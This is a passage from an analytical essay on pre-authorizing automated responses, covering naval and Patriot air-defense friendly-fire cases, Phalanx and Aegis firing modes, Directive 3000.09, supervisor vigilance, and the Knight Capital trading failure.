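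Cox largely confirms this. He writes that the ships broke standing orders by entering Iranian waters, that Less did not know where they were when he approved the attack on the boats, and that the Iranians had fired only a short burst near the helicopter, probably as a warning. Rogers denied in interviews that he had ever been in Iranian waters.

The helicopter had broken a limit too. Its pilot testified that he had flown closer to the boats than the four miles his orders allowed, though he later denied doing so. Anyone with a chart can check whether a ship has crossed a line, without the judgment needed to decide whether an aircraft four miles off means harm. Obeying either limit might have kept the Vincennes out of the gunfight that took up most of her captain's attention. Headquarters could have enforced the territorial waters limit by asking for the ship's position before granting permission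 to fire. An inquiry into a wrongful response should therefore begin with the earliest broken limit, even if the final decision looks reasonable on its own.

The critics' case is weaker on the last few minutes. Rogers let the contact come ten miles closer than his announced firing point, which does not suggest he was eager to shoot. Carlson also accepts some responsibility, since his own specialists had identified the civilian code and he could have spoken up.

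### Two recent cases

Better equipment has not eliminated this error. In December 2024, during a night of drone and missile attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the ship had mistaken two returning American jets for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. It faulted the captain's decision given the information he had, the lack of training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, and a control-room team that did not challenge him effectively. Because the jets were based on a carrier in the same group, the Gettysburg had far better means of recognizing them than the Vincennes had of recognizing an Iranian airliner.

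On March 2, 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot them down during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

The more detailed accounts come from unnamed people. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles at the jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* notes that the story relied on three people familiar with initial reports. The site thought the damage to one jet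 seemed to fit an attack from the air, but it could not confirm the story. 19FortyFive's *The End of 104-0* mentions other reports that blamed missiles fired from the ground. By September, the US Congressional Research Service was listing all three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, but that establishes only which side fired.

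Both types of aircraft carry equipment that identifies them to friendly forces. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) calls the failure to identify the F-15Es the most important missing piece. A former US fighter pilot quoted by NDTV said that even jets with their transponders off would not have been legitimate targets, because "if they're just flying, that's not hostile intent." Carlson had reasoned much the same way about a supposed F-14 in 1988. The Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, since the drone had hit Port Shuaiba less than a day earlier.

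### Which mistakes change the rules

In the Gulf, the rules of engagement clearly loosened after a failure to act, but did not clearly tighten after a wrongful act. After the Stark, the Navy rewrote its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait, although the old rules had been adequate. After the Vincennes, precautions were tightened through changes to displays, training, warnings and airline routes, while the investigator advised leaving the rules alone.

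The captain who held fire lost his command, while the captain who shot down an airliner kept his and later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration. The cases differ, since a captain who fails to protect his ship has failed at a basic duty. But any officer who compared them would have learned that firing unnecessarily was less risky for a career than failing to fire when necessary.

The error test helps show what the Navy left out. If waiting would lead to 37 deaths, as it did on the Stark, and a wrong shot would kill two airmen on a harmless patrol, firing is justified when the chance of an attack is above 2/39, or about 5%. If a wrong shot would kill the 290 people on an airliner, the threshold is 290/327, or about 89%. A navy may reasonably give its own sailors more weight than strangers, and a missile might kill far more than 37. Even so, a rule revised with only the Stark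 in mind would suit the first case but not the second.

Anyone who revises an authorization after a failure should therefore check how the new wording would handle the opposite mistake. The 1987 drafters could have asked what a captain should do about an airliner that left Bandar Abbas late, flew low and did not answer its radio. They might then have listed the signs that count against firing, such as a steady climb, and required someone to read the altitude from the instrument before a launch.

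## Limiting the response and choosing the mode: naval point defense

A captain with less than a minute to decide can still ask someone to read an altitude off a screen, but a missile one mile from the ship hits in about five seconds, so navies let a machine fire the last shots. People decide beforehand when the machine may fire, in which direction, and at which targets.

### How Phalanx fires

The US Navy's main gun for this job is Phalanx, in service since 1980. It is a six-barreled 20 mm gun that shares one mount with its own radars and computer, and its effective range is about a mile. In automatic mode it works in five steps:

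1. A search radar spins inside the mount's white dome and measures the range, bearing and speed of each contact.
2. The computer checks whether the contact is coming closer, whether its speed falls within a set band, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. It ranks the contacts that pass.
3. A second radar follows the most dangerous one precisely while the gun turns toward it.
4. The gun opens fire when the target comes within range.
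5. The second radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim by the distance between them. Firing stops when the contact no longer passes the tests in step 2.

Phalanx does not check the radio codes that identify friendly aircraft. A friendly jet flying fast enough toward the ship would pass the same tests as a missile, so the crew has to protect the jet by choosing the right mode. In standby, the gun can't fire. In manual mode, the system finds and tracks a target, but a sailor gives the order to fire. In automatic mode, the gun fires unless a sailor presses the hold-fire button. The crew can also adjust what counts as a threat, and built-in stops keep the gun from shooting into the ship's structure.

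The hold-fire button gives less control than it seems to, because current versions of the gun fire 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. If a sailor takes two seconds to notice a mistake and press the button, the gun has already fired 150 rounds. The full magazine of 1,550 lasts about 21 seconds. The crew's main decision is therefore whether to turn on automatic mode at all. The error test's C is very large when friendly jets are passing close by, but it is tiny on an empty sea, where a captain who expects missiles loses little by letting the gun fire at anything that fits its criteria.

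### The modes of Aegis

Aegis, the radar and weapons system on American cruisers and destroyers, has a much longer range. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), and some of its missiles can hit aircraft more than 100 km away, where airliners also fly. Aegis crews also have more ways to divide the work with the machine, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 autonomous weapons directive, describes four modes in *Army of None* (2018).

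| Mode | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks contacts | Choose the target and direct the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out how to hit contacts that fit a rule | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the steps | Take one positive action before launch |
| Auto-Special | Fires on contacts that fit a rule | Nothing, but can intervene |

Auto-Special is the only supervised automatic mode in Aegis. The name "Auto SM" is misleading because nothing launches in that mode until someone acts. The crew activates these modes through rules, so a ship can let Aegis fire automatically on one narrow kind of threat and require a person to act before it fires on anything else.

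Montgomery (2019) reports in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, that the Navy deliberately puts a person between the system's choice of a weapon and the launch. An officer can also disable the ship's missile launchers with the key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch, regardless of what the software has selected. Operators told her that the decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer. They also doubted the system, partly because they did not fully understand how its rules combined.

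Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous. Her paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea. A destroyer's crew has set Aegis to wait for permission, so it doesn't stop the supersonic missiles that hit the ship less than five seconds after the alarm. She is right about the timing, but nearly every contact near a ship in peacetime is harmless, and she acknowledges that an accidental launch in the South China Sea could look to China like an attack. A captain could address both concerns with an automatic rule that little except a supersonic missile flying just above the waves would trigger.

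Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, expects crews to rely more on automation. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis*, Rich Calabrese, a director at the company, says Aegis "theoretically could operate fully autonomously" and that crews choose how far to trust it. He calls supervising an automatic mode "command by negation." Calabrese's company sells automation, but his argument for automation holds for the fastest missiles. It is much weaker for slow aircraft, which leave minutes for a decision.

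### Writing the rule in advance

Crews type if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, into Aegis at a console. According to Montgomery, the conditions can cover a contact's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, how close it will pass to the ship, and how it answers an identification signal. Crews study the likely threats before they deploy and should revise the rules when the ship moves to another region.

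Here is an invented rule for a destroyer that expects cruise missiles from a coast to its east:

*If an air contact is within 25 km, on a bearing between 045° and 135°, below 300 m, faster than 250 m/s, on a course that will pass within 2 km of the ship, and has returned no friendly or civilian code, launch two interceptors and then check the result. Launch no more than eight interceptors in total. The rule expires after six hours unless the captain renews it.*

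Suppose three contacts come within 25 km while the rule is in force.

| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Returning friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing 045°–135° | 080° (met) | 060° (met) | 100° (met) |
| Below 300 m | 5 m (met) | 3,500 m (not met) | 200 m (met) |
| Faster than 250 m/s | 300 m/s (met) | 195 m/s (not met) | 260 m/s (met) |
| Will pass within 2 km | 0.1 km (met) | 1 km (met) | 1.5 km (met) |
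| No friendly or civilian code | No code (met) | Civilian code (not met) | Friendly code (not met) |
| Result | Launch two | Do not launch | Do not launch |

The airliner fails three of the conditions for firing, so it would be safe even with a dead transponder and a pilot who ignored the radio. Iran Air Flight 655's recorded altitude and speed would have kept it safe in the same way. The jet is safe only because of its transponder code, so if battle damage has knocked out the transponder, the jet meets every condition and the destroyer fires.

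Raising the speed threshold to 280 m/s would spare the jet, but it would also spare more missiles. An enemy missile similar to the American Harpoon, which flies at roughly 240 m/s, would already fall below the 250 m/s threshold. Telling friendly pilots to return above 600 m and slower than 200 m/s would be better, because a damaged jet could then also show by its altitude and speed that it was friendly. An enemy could copy this behavior, but a missile flying high and slow is easier to see and shoot down.

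Rules can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one rule labels every silent contact from the east "hostile," and another lets Aegis fire on any hostile contact within 20 km. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, but together they would let Aegis destroy a silent airliner at any altitude, because the second rule checks only the label and the range. A crew therefore has to run its test contacts through the whole set of active rules.

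### Five kinds of limit

The invented rule contains four kinds of limit, and the Fire Inhibit Switch adds a fifth. Each protects against a different mistake.

| Limit | Example | Protects against | Does not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Speed, altitude and code | Firing at something harmless | Firing at a harmless contact that behaves like a missile |
| Place | Bearings and range | Hitting friends or bystanders whose positions the crew knows | Hitting a ship that has moved into the permitted area |
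| Time | Six hours | A rule that outlasts the danger | Mistakes during the six hours |
| Ammunition | Two interceptors per contact, eight in total | Repeated errors, and decoys that empty the launchers | The first wrong shot |
| Key or switch | Fire Inhibit Switch | A software fault or a wrong entry at the console | Mistakes once the crew has enabled the launchers |

Some limits work without any action by the crew. The US Army used a land version of Phalanx to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. At sea, rounds that miss usually fall into the water, but around a base they could fall on houses, so the land version fires shells that self-destruct in flight.

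On October 13, 1989, the crew of USS El Paso, an amphibious cargo ship, fired its Phalanx gun at a target drone during an exercise off the US East Coast. The gun hit the drone, but the system treated the falling wreck as a threat and fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a sailor. A limit of one burst per drone might have prevented the death, and a block on firing toward the Iwo Jima would have. The block would have had to follow the Iwo Jima's position, because a fixed range of bearings goes out of date as ships move.

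Even a successful intercept can kill someone on the defended ship. In February 1983, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Antrim destroyed a drone at close range, but debris skipped off the water into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor. The crew could have kept the drone on a course well to one side of the ship. They can't control the course of a real missile, which is a good reason to intercept it farther out whenever possible.

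On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile approached a group of allied ships. The battleship USS Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was hurt. The crew had good reason to use automatic mode with a missile on the way, but the gun needed a limit to keep it from firing toward the Missouri.

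Manual approval did not prevent the accident of June 4, 1996. The Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practicing in the Pacific west of Hawaii against a target towed by a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft, and the ship's Phalanx gun shot down the A-6 instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft had left the gun's engagement area. The officer could have avoided the accident by keeping the gun in standby until the pilot reported that he was clear.

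Keeping a weapon in standby has its own risk. The USS Stark's Phalanx, the ship's last defense, was in standby when Iraqi missiles hit in 1987, so it never fired.

On January 30, 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. US officials said the missile had come within about a mile of the ship. American destroyers there usually stopped attacks much farther out with missiles, so this one had got past the outer defenses. The interception is good evidence that the gun can work in combat, but one success is little evidence of how often it would work. Public accounts do not establish whether the gun was in automatic mode. With about five seconds left, a sailor could have done little more than press a button to fire a shot the system had already prepared.

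### Why missiles are easier to authorize against than people

Almost nothing harmless flies 5 m above the sea at 300 m/s straight toward a warship, so the measurements that trigger the response also show that an attack is under way, and nobody has to guess at intent. A missile has nobody on board, so destroying one by mistake does little harm, provided that the rounds and debris fall in the sea.

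No comparable measurement exists for people. A soldier and a farmer walk at the same speed, and a farmer's tool can look like a rifle. Even a correctly identified enemy soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the law of war then forbids attacking him. People on foot also usually move slowly enough for a human to have time to decide.

Pentagon policy distinguishes people from "materiel," which it uses to mean military equipment, including manned aircraft and tanks. By that definition, the A-6 that the Yugiri shot down was materiel, although it had two people aboard. A weapon barred from targeting people can therefore still kill them, and the crews of friendly aircraft still depend on the rule's speed, altitude and identification limits.

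Drones make those limits harder to set. Many attack drones fly at around 50 m/s, about as fast as a light aircraft or a helicopter. If the destroyer's crew lowered the speed threshold from 250 to 40 m/s to catch them, the system would also fire on a low-flying helicopter with a broken transponder. But a drone at 50 m/s takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 km, so the crew can have a person decide whether to fire on slow contacts and reserve automatic fire for fast ones.

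### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version of Directive 3000.09, turns several of these limits into general requirements. The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator again. Its controls must show clearly what the system will do by itself, what the operator has to do, and how to switch its functions on and off.

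Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before the military fields them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs takes part both times. The directive exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against materiel targets in attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise
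- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets

Phalanx and the automatic modes of Aegis belong in the second group when they protect their own ship. The exemption makes sense because it covers situations in which the time test rules out case-by-case approval and the targets are comparatively easy to recognize. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and trained operators.

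The exemption depends on how the military uses a weapon, so the same gun would lose the exemption if a commander sent it out to hunt for targets. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that goes beyond the exempt uses. The 2023 text expanded the 2012 version's exempt uses by adding the defense of uncrewed vehicles and letting a networked weapon stationed elsewhere protect a base. The second change weakens the geographic limit, since "local defense" no longer requires the gun to be beside what it defends.

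In cases of urgent military need, the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not cover mines, such as the CAPTOR, or cyberspace capabilities. Software like the utility's would therefore fall outside it even if the military ran the substation.

The 2023 rules may not last much longer. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed them as the latest update. The White House memorandum of June 5 set a 90-day deadline for a new version, which fell on September 3. It also requires a review each year afterward, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. Just Security described the update as pending on July 24, so anyone relying on the exemptions should check whether a newer text has kept them.

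Other military guidance has already moved toward more automation. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true only if "AI" excludes Phalanx, which has selected and struck targets in automatic mode for decades. But Phalanx does so within about a mile of the ship it protects, and a general targeting doctrine would need to state its own limits on location and target type.

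## Keeping a supervisor who can stop it: the Patriot missile system

A sailor watching Phalanx has almost no time to stop a wrong shot. Crews of the Army's Patriot system usually have a little longer, and the Army relied on them to catch the system's mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews failed to catch two mistakes, and three friendly airmen died.

### What the supervisor does

Two soldiers control a Patriot battery from a van mounted on a truck. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes their work, drawing on Riggs's time as a television reporter with a Patriot unit in Kuwait. The soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. The assistant selects a contact to start identifying it, and the officer decides what to do. Each contact appears as a symbol that shows how the computer has classified it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The operator has to open a separate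 tab to see the measurements behind the symbol, such as speed.

Like Phalanx, Patriot can wait for an operator's approval (semi-automatic mode) or fire unless an operator stops it (automatic mode). To stop Patriot from firing in automatic mode, the operator must notice the engagement, doubt the symbol on the display, find a reading that contradicts it and intervene before the launch. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight if time remains.

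Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode," with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces this design to Safeguard, an American defense against nuclear missiles from the early 1970s. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes where friendly aircraft also fly.

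The Army knew this was a problem. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to handle each step. The apparent success made the Army confident in the mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of relying on it, but the Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training.

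### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

At 2:48 a.m. Kuwaiti time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, flying straight at the battery. The battery sent a radio query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply. The crew launched an interceptor in what they believed was self-defense, killing the pilot and navigator.

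Two kinds of identification had failed. The Tornado should have answered with an encrypted code, but its equipment had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have displayed the fault. The battery could not check the simpler codes that all coalition aircraft used because it had not loaded them. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that this left the crew dependent on a single source of identification.

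The ministry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two estimates may count from different moments, but neither source explains the difference. The ministry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

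Two days later, a radar targeted a US Air Force F-16. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. Like the Patriot crew, the pilot had treated an unidentified signal as an attack, and no supervisor in a Patriot van could have prevented his mistake.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they had batteries stay in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. On April 2 a battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. A second battery reported it too, and the battalion's command post confirmed it. According to Hawley, the officer in charge there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for them to prepare, but he had forgotten, or did not know,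 that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. The shot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing a summary from Central Command, reports instead that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs's unnamed sources agree with Hawley that an order to ready the launchers led to an automatic launch. If they are right, the commanders had added a human check without making clear to the person performing it that readying the launchers would cause them to fire.

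The accounts also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command said that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor, searching for a target with its own seeker, found the F/A-18. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

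Riggs reports that another crew, at a battery about 100 miles to the south, held fire that night. They saw the F/A-18 accompanying White's change on their screen from an unknown contact to a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they were farther away and had time to examine the flight data. The crew near Karbala could have checked the same kind of data, but the interceptors launched before anyone did.

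### Eleven shots

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were fratricides (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, nevertheless called the missile defense "a substantial success." It counted eight of the nine intercepts as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged hurt anyone.

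Both judgments are fair, because they answer different questions. The nine missiles matter to a commander who wants to know whether Patriot protects troops. A pilot cares about the chance of being shot down on a given flight, which was about one in 20,000, since coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The 18% shows how far to trust a decision to fire, and on that measure the record was poor. The Tornado was the only contact that US crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile.

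Even the 18% overstates the reliability of the computer's alarms, because crews ignored many of them. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, crews destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and let six others go because of where they would land. If there were 200 false tracks and 15 real ones, only about 7% of the alarms were real. This doesn't measure the operators' skill, since many false tracks may have threatened nothing they had to defend, but it suggests that their skepticism was necessary.

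### Why the crews did not stop it

Investigators blamed the software, the degree of automation, weak communications and the crews' training. These explanations do not fit the two shootdowns equally well.

| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The software misclassified the target | Strong: the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet | Strong: the system reported a ballistic missile |
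| Too much automation for the threat | Weaker: by the ministry's account, the crew launched | Strong: readying the launchers started an automatic launch |
| Poor links between units | Strong: the battery lacked data links and identification codes | Mixed: the units were in contact and confirmed one another's mistake |
| Crews trained to trust the system | Strong: the Army taught them to fire early | Strong: they relied on the symbol before checking the data |

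The misclassification started both chains of events, but the Army could not have expected perfect software. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from around the world, and the British investigators thought they should have covered only the Iraqi threat. Narrower criteria would have been an easy way to reduce false alarms without giving up protection against the missiles Iraq had.

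The Defense Science Board put more weight on the mismatch between Patriot's design and the war in Iraq. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic system would make sense. In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered the enemy missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. The board recommended more human control. That would probably have helped prevent the F/A-18 shootdown, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had control and fired anyway.

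Better links would have helped the Tornado's battery, which lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The F/A-18 case shows that links between similar sensors are not enough. If two radars each make a certain error once in 100 cases, independently, they will both make it only once in 10,000, but if the same interference affects both, the chance may still be as high as one in 100. According to Central Command's summary, the crews were "increasingly confident" as the reports accumulated. A report from a different kind of sensor, or from someone who knew where the Navy's jets were, would have been better evidence than a report from another Patriot radar.

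Training seems to best explain why supervision failed in both cases. The Army's inquiry criticized training that emphasized "rote drills," and Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly, firing early and trusting the system without question. Operational tests before the war had shown that the system misclassified targets, but this did not reach the training courses.

Warnings also did not always reach the crews. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the Army acknowledged in an internal report that nobody had told the units in Kuwait. Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" when the system mistook an F/A-18 for a missile. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice recognizing them. Pilots were worried too, and avoiding Patriot missiles was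 one of the main concerns in White's last email home, according to UPI (2003).

Punishing the crews would therefore have done little good. Investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the command post officer for not aborting the interceptors, but Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the recommended reprimand was unjustified because the crews had done what the Army taught them.

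### The remedies and the tests

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force's first remedy was to bar Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. This protected pilots, but getting approval would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested against one. Similar limits were still in place in 2017, according to Hawley.

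The British recommended checking every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every way it could fail. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and a fix for the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in exercises for years. The Army changed Patriot's software. Because two soldiers in a van no longer seemed enough, it also introduced a larger command center where more people could see the wider situation before a launch.

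The Army trained a unit to test these changes from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley's team saw the unit finish its scheduled training without meeting its performance goals. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent." The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the training standard provided. The request to release the software mostly left out these human problems.

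Later tests found the same weakness. DOT&E's *Patriot*, the Pentagon testing office's assessment for fiscal year 2013, found that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements," as it had been in two earlier tests. The results were worse because the Army had moved many experienced operators out of the test unit beforehand. But an army that routinely transfers people will also have inexperienced crews in a war. In 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong and teaching operators to question it, but he added that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

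The Navy has had similar trouble. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) traces the USS Gettysburg's mistake in the Red Sea partly to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Why monitoring a reliable machine is hard

Hawley argues that supervising automation is harder than it looks. When the system usually works, operators spend long periods watching nothing happen, and people are bad at staying alert while doing so. They also come to trust the system and skip checks. Because they rarely handle an engagement themselves, they gradually lose the skills and the feel for the situation that they would need to take over. The cases the system gets wrong tend to be the unusual ones, which require the most skill.

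An Army general described the result to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if a soldier sits at the controls.

Supervision is harder because trusting the system is often the right choice. Suppose an operator catches half of all false alarms but wrongly refuses 2% of real ones. If 990 of 1,000 alarms are real, the operator prevents five mistaken shots and lets about 20 missiles through. If only 70 are real, the same operator prevents 465 mistaken shots and lets one or two missiles through. A supervisor's value therefore depends on how often the system is wrong in the current setting. The crews in Iraq had learned to trust the system in training, where the false tracks did not appear.

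The day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, the screen at the battery near Karbala showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post and had permission to fire. The officers no longer trusted the system and held fire, and the sources believed that the contacts were friendly aircraft. The same unit supervised well once it had seen the machine fail. Crews would do much better to learn this in training, and Hawley recommends exposing them to difficult cases that teach them when to trust the system.

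Simulators can help, but Hawley warns that they rarely reproduce the extreme situations in which a person has to intervene. He still thinks a highly automatic mode is clearly necessary in a large missile attack.

His 2017 report summarizes research and long experience but includes no controlled experiment that isolates the loss of skill. The Patriot tests are consistent with his argument, but poor training alone could also explain their results. Experiments on drivers who take back control from automated cars test more directly how quickly a person can resume control, and they are the main evidence for a recent proposal to guarantee supervisors more time.

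### The five-second proposal

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, published in 2026 by ARI, a US policy group, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. According to ARI, driving studies show that people given less than about three seconds cannot build even a minimal understanding of the situation, and that extra time adds little after about seven seconds. ARI also cites combat research in which soldiers became significantly worse at telling friend from enemy when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds, twice the proposed minimum.

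The lower limit is plausible, and it supports Hawley's point that people do not take over instantly. But ARI doesn't name the studies, and driving differs from air defense because a driver who looks up sees the actual road, while a Patriot operator sees a symbol that already contains the computer's conclusion. The upper limit is weaker evidence and does not show that a longer pause would be harmful. A soldier looking at ten-second-old positions has worse information, but one who waits ten seconds while the positions stay current may have better information.

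The proposal excludes systems that protect vehicles from rockets, guns that shoot down mortar shells, and other defenses against incoming munitions, because the munition's flight time limits how long a defender has to respond. Commanders could also waive the rule. It would mainly cover non-urgent attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. The delay would matter little there, since a drone flying at 50 m/s covers only 250 m in five seconds. ARI acknowledges that an enemy without such a rule would gain some advantage in speed.

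These exceptions would probably have covered both Patriot shootdowns, because the crews believed they were firing at incoming missiles. The exceptions would have depended on the same mistaken classification. A rule that exempts "incoming munitions" should therefore specify how the system establishes that a target is one, for example by requiring a speed that no friendly aircraft in the area can reach.

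The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may also have had five seconds already. ARI relies on the estimate of less than ten seconds and does not mention the British estimate of about a minute. It concedes that its rule might not have prevented the shootdown and claims only that more time can make a solution possible. The crew of the Vincennes had several minutes and still shot down an airliner, because nobody read the altitude correctly to the captain.

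A pause does little to help the operator catch a wrong classification unless it brings new information. The southern battery used its extra time to look at flight data, and that check probably saved a pilot's life. A better rule would display the target's measured speed and altitude beside the symbol during the pause and require the operator to confirm that they fit the classification. Even this might not have saved White, because if interference had created a false track with the speed of a missile, the measurements would have matched the symbol. Only a separate source, such as the Navy's knowledge of where its own jets were, could then have shown the crew that something was wrong.

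## Testing against error, deception and other automatic systems

Before switching on an authorization, an institution should test it and show the results to the people who will use it, which the Army did not do with Patriot. Most tests check for mistakes in the rule or in the software that carries it out. The institution should also run separate tests for opponents who try to deceive the trigger and for other automatic systems that react to the response.

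### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares in 2012. Its automatic router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes how the router went wrong on August 1, 2012.

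Knight had just installed new code on the router's servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. That function originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter without retesting the function. When the first orders arrived, the missed server started the old function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

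In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to the router. Its monitoring screen did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those servers too.

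Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under its rule requiring brokers to control the risks of automated trading.

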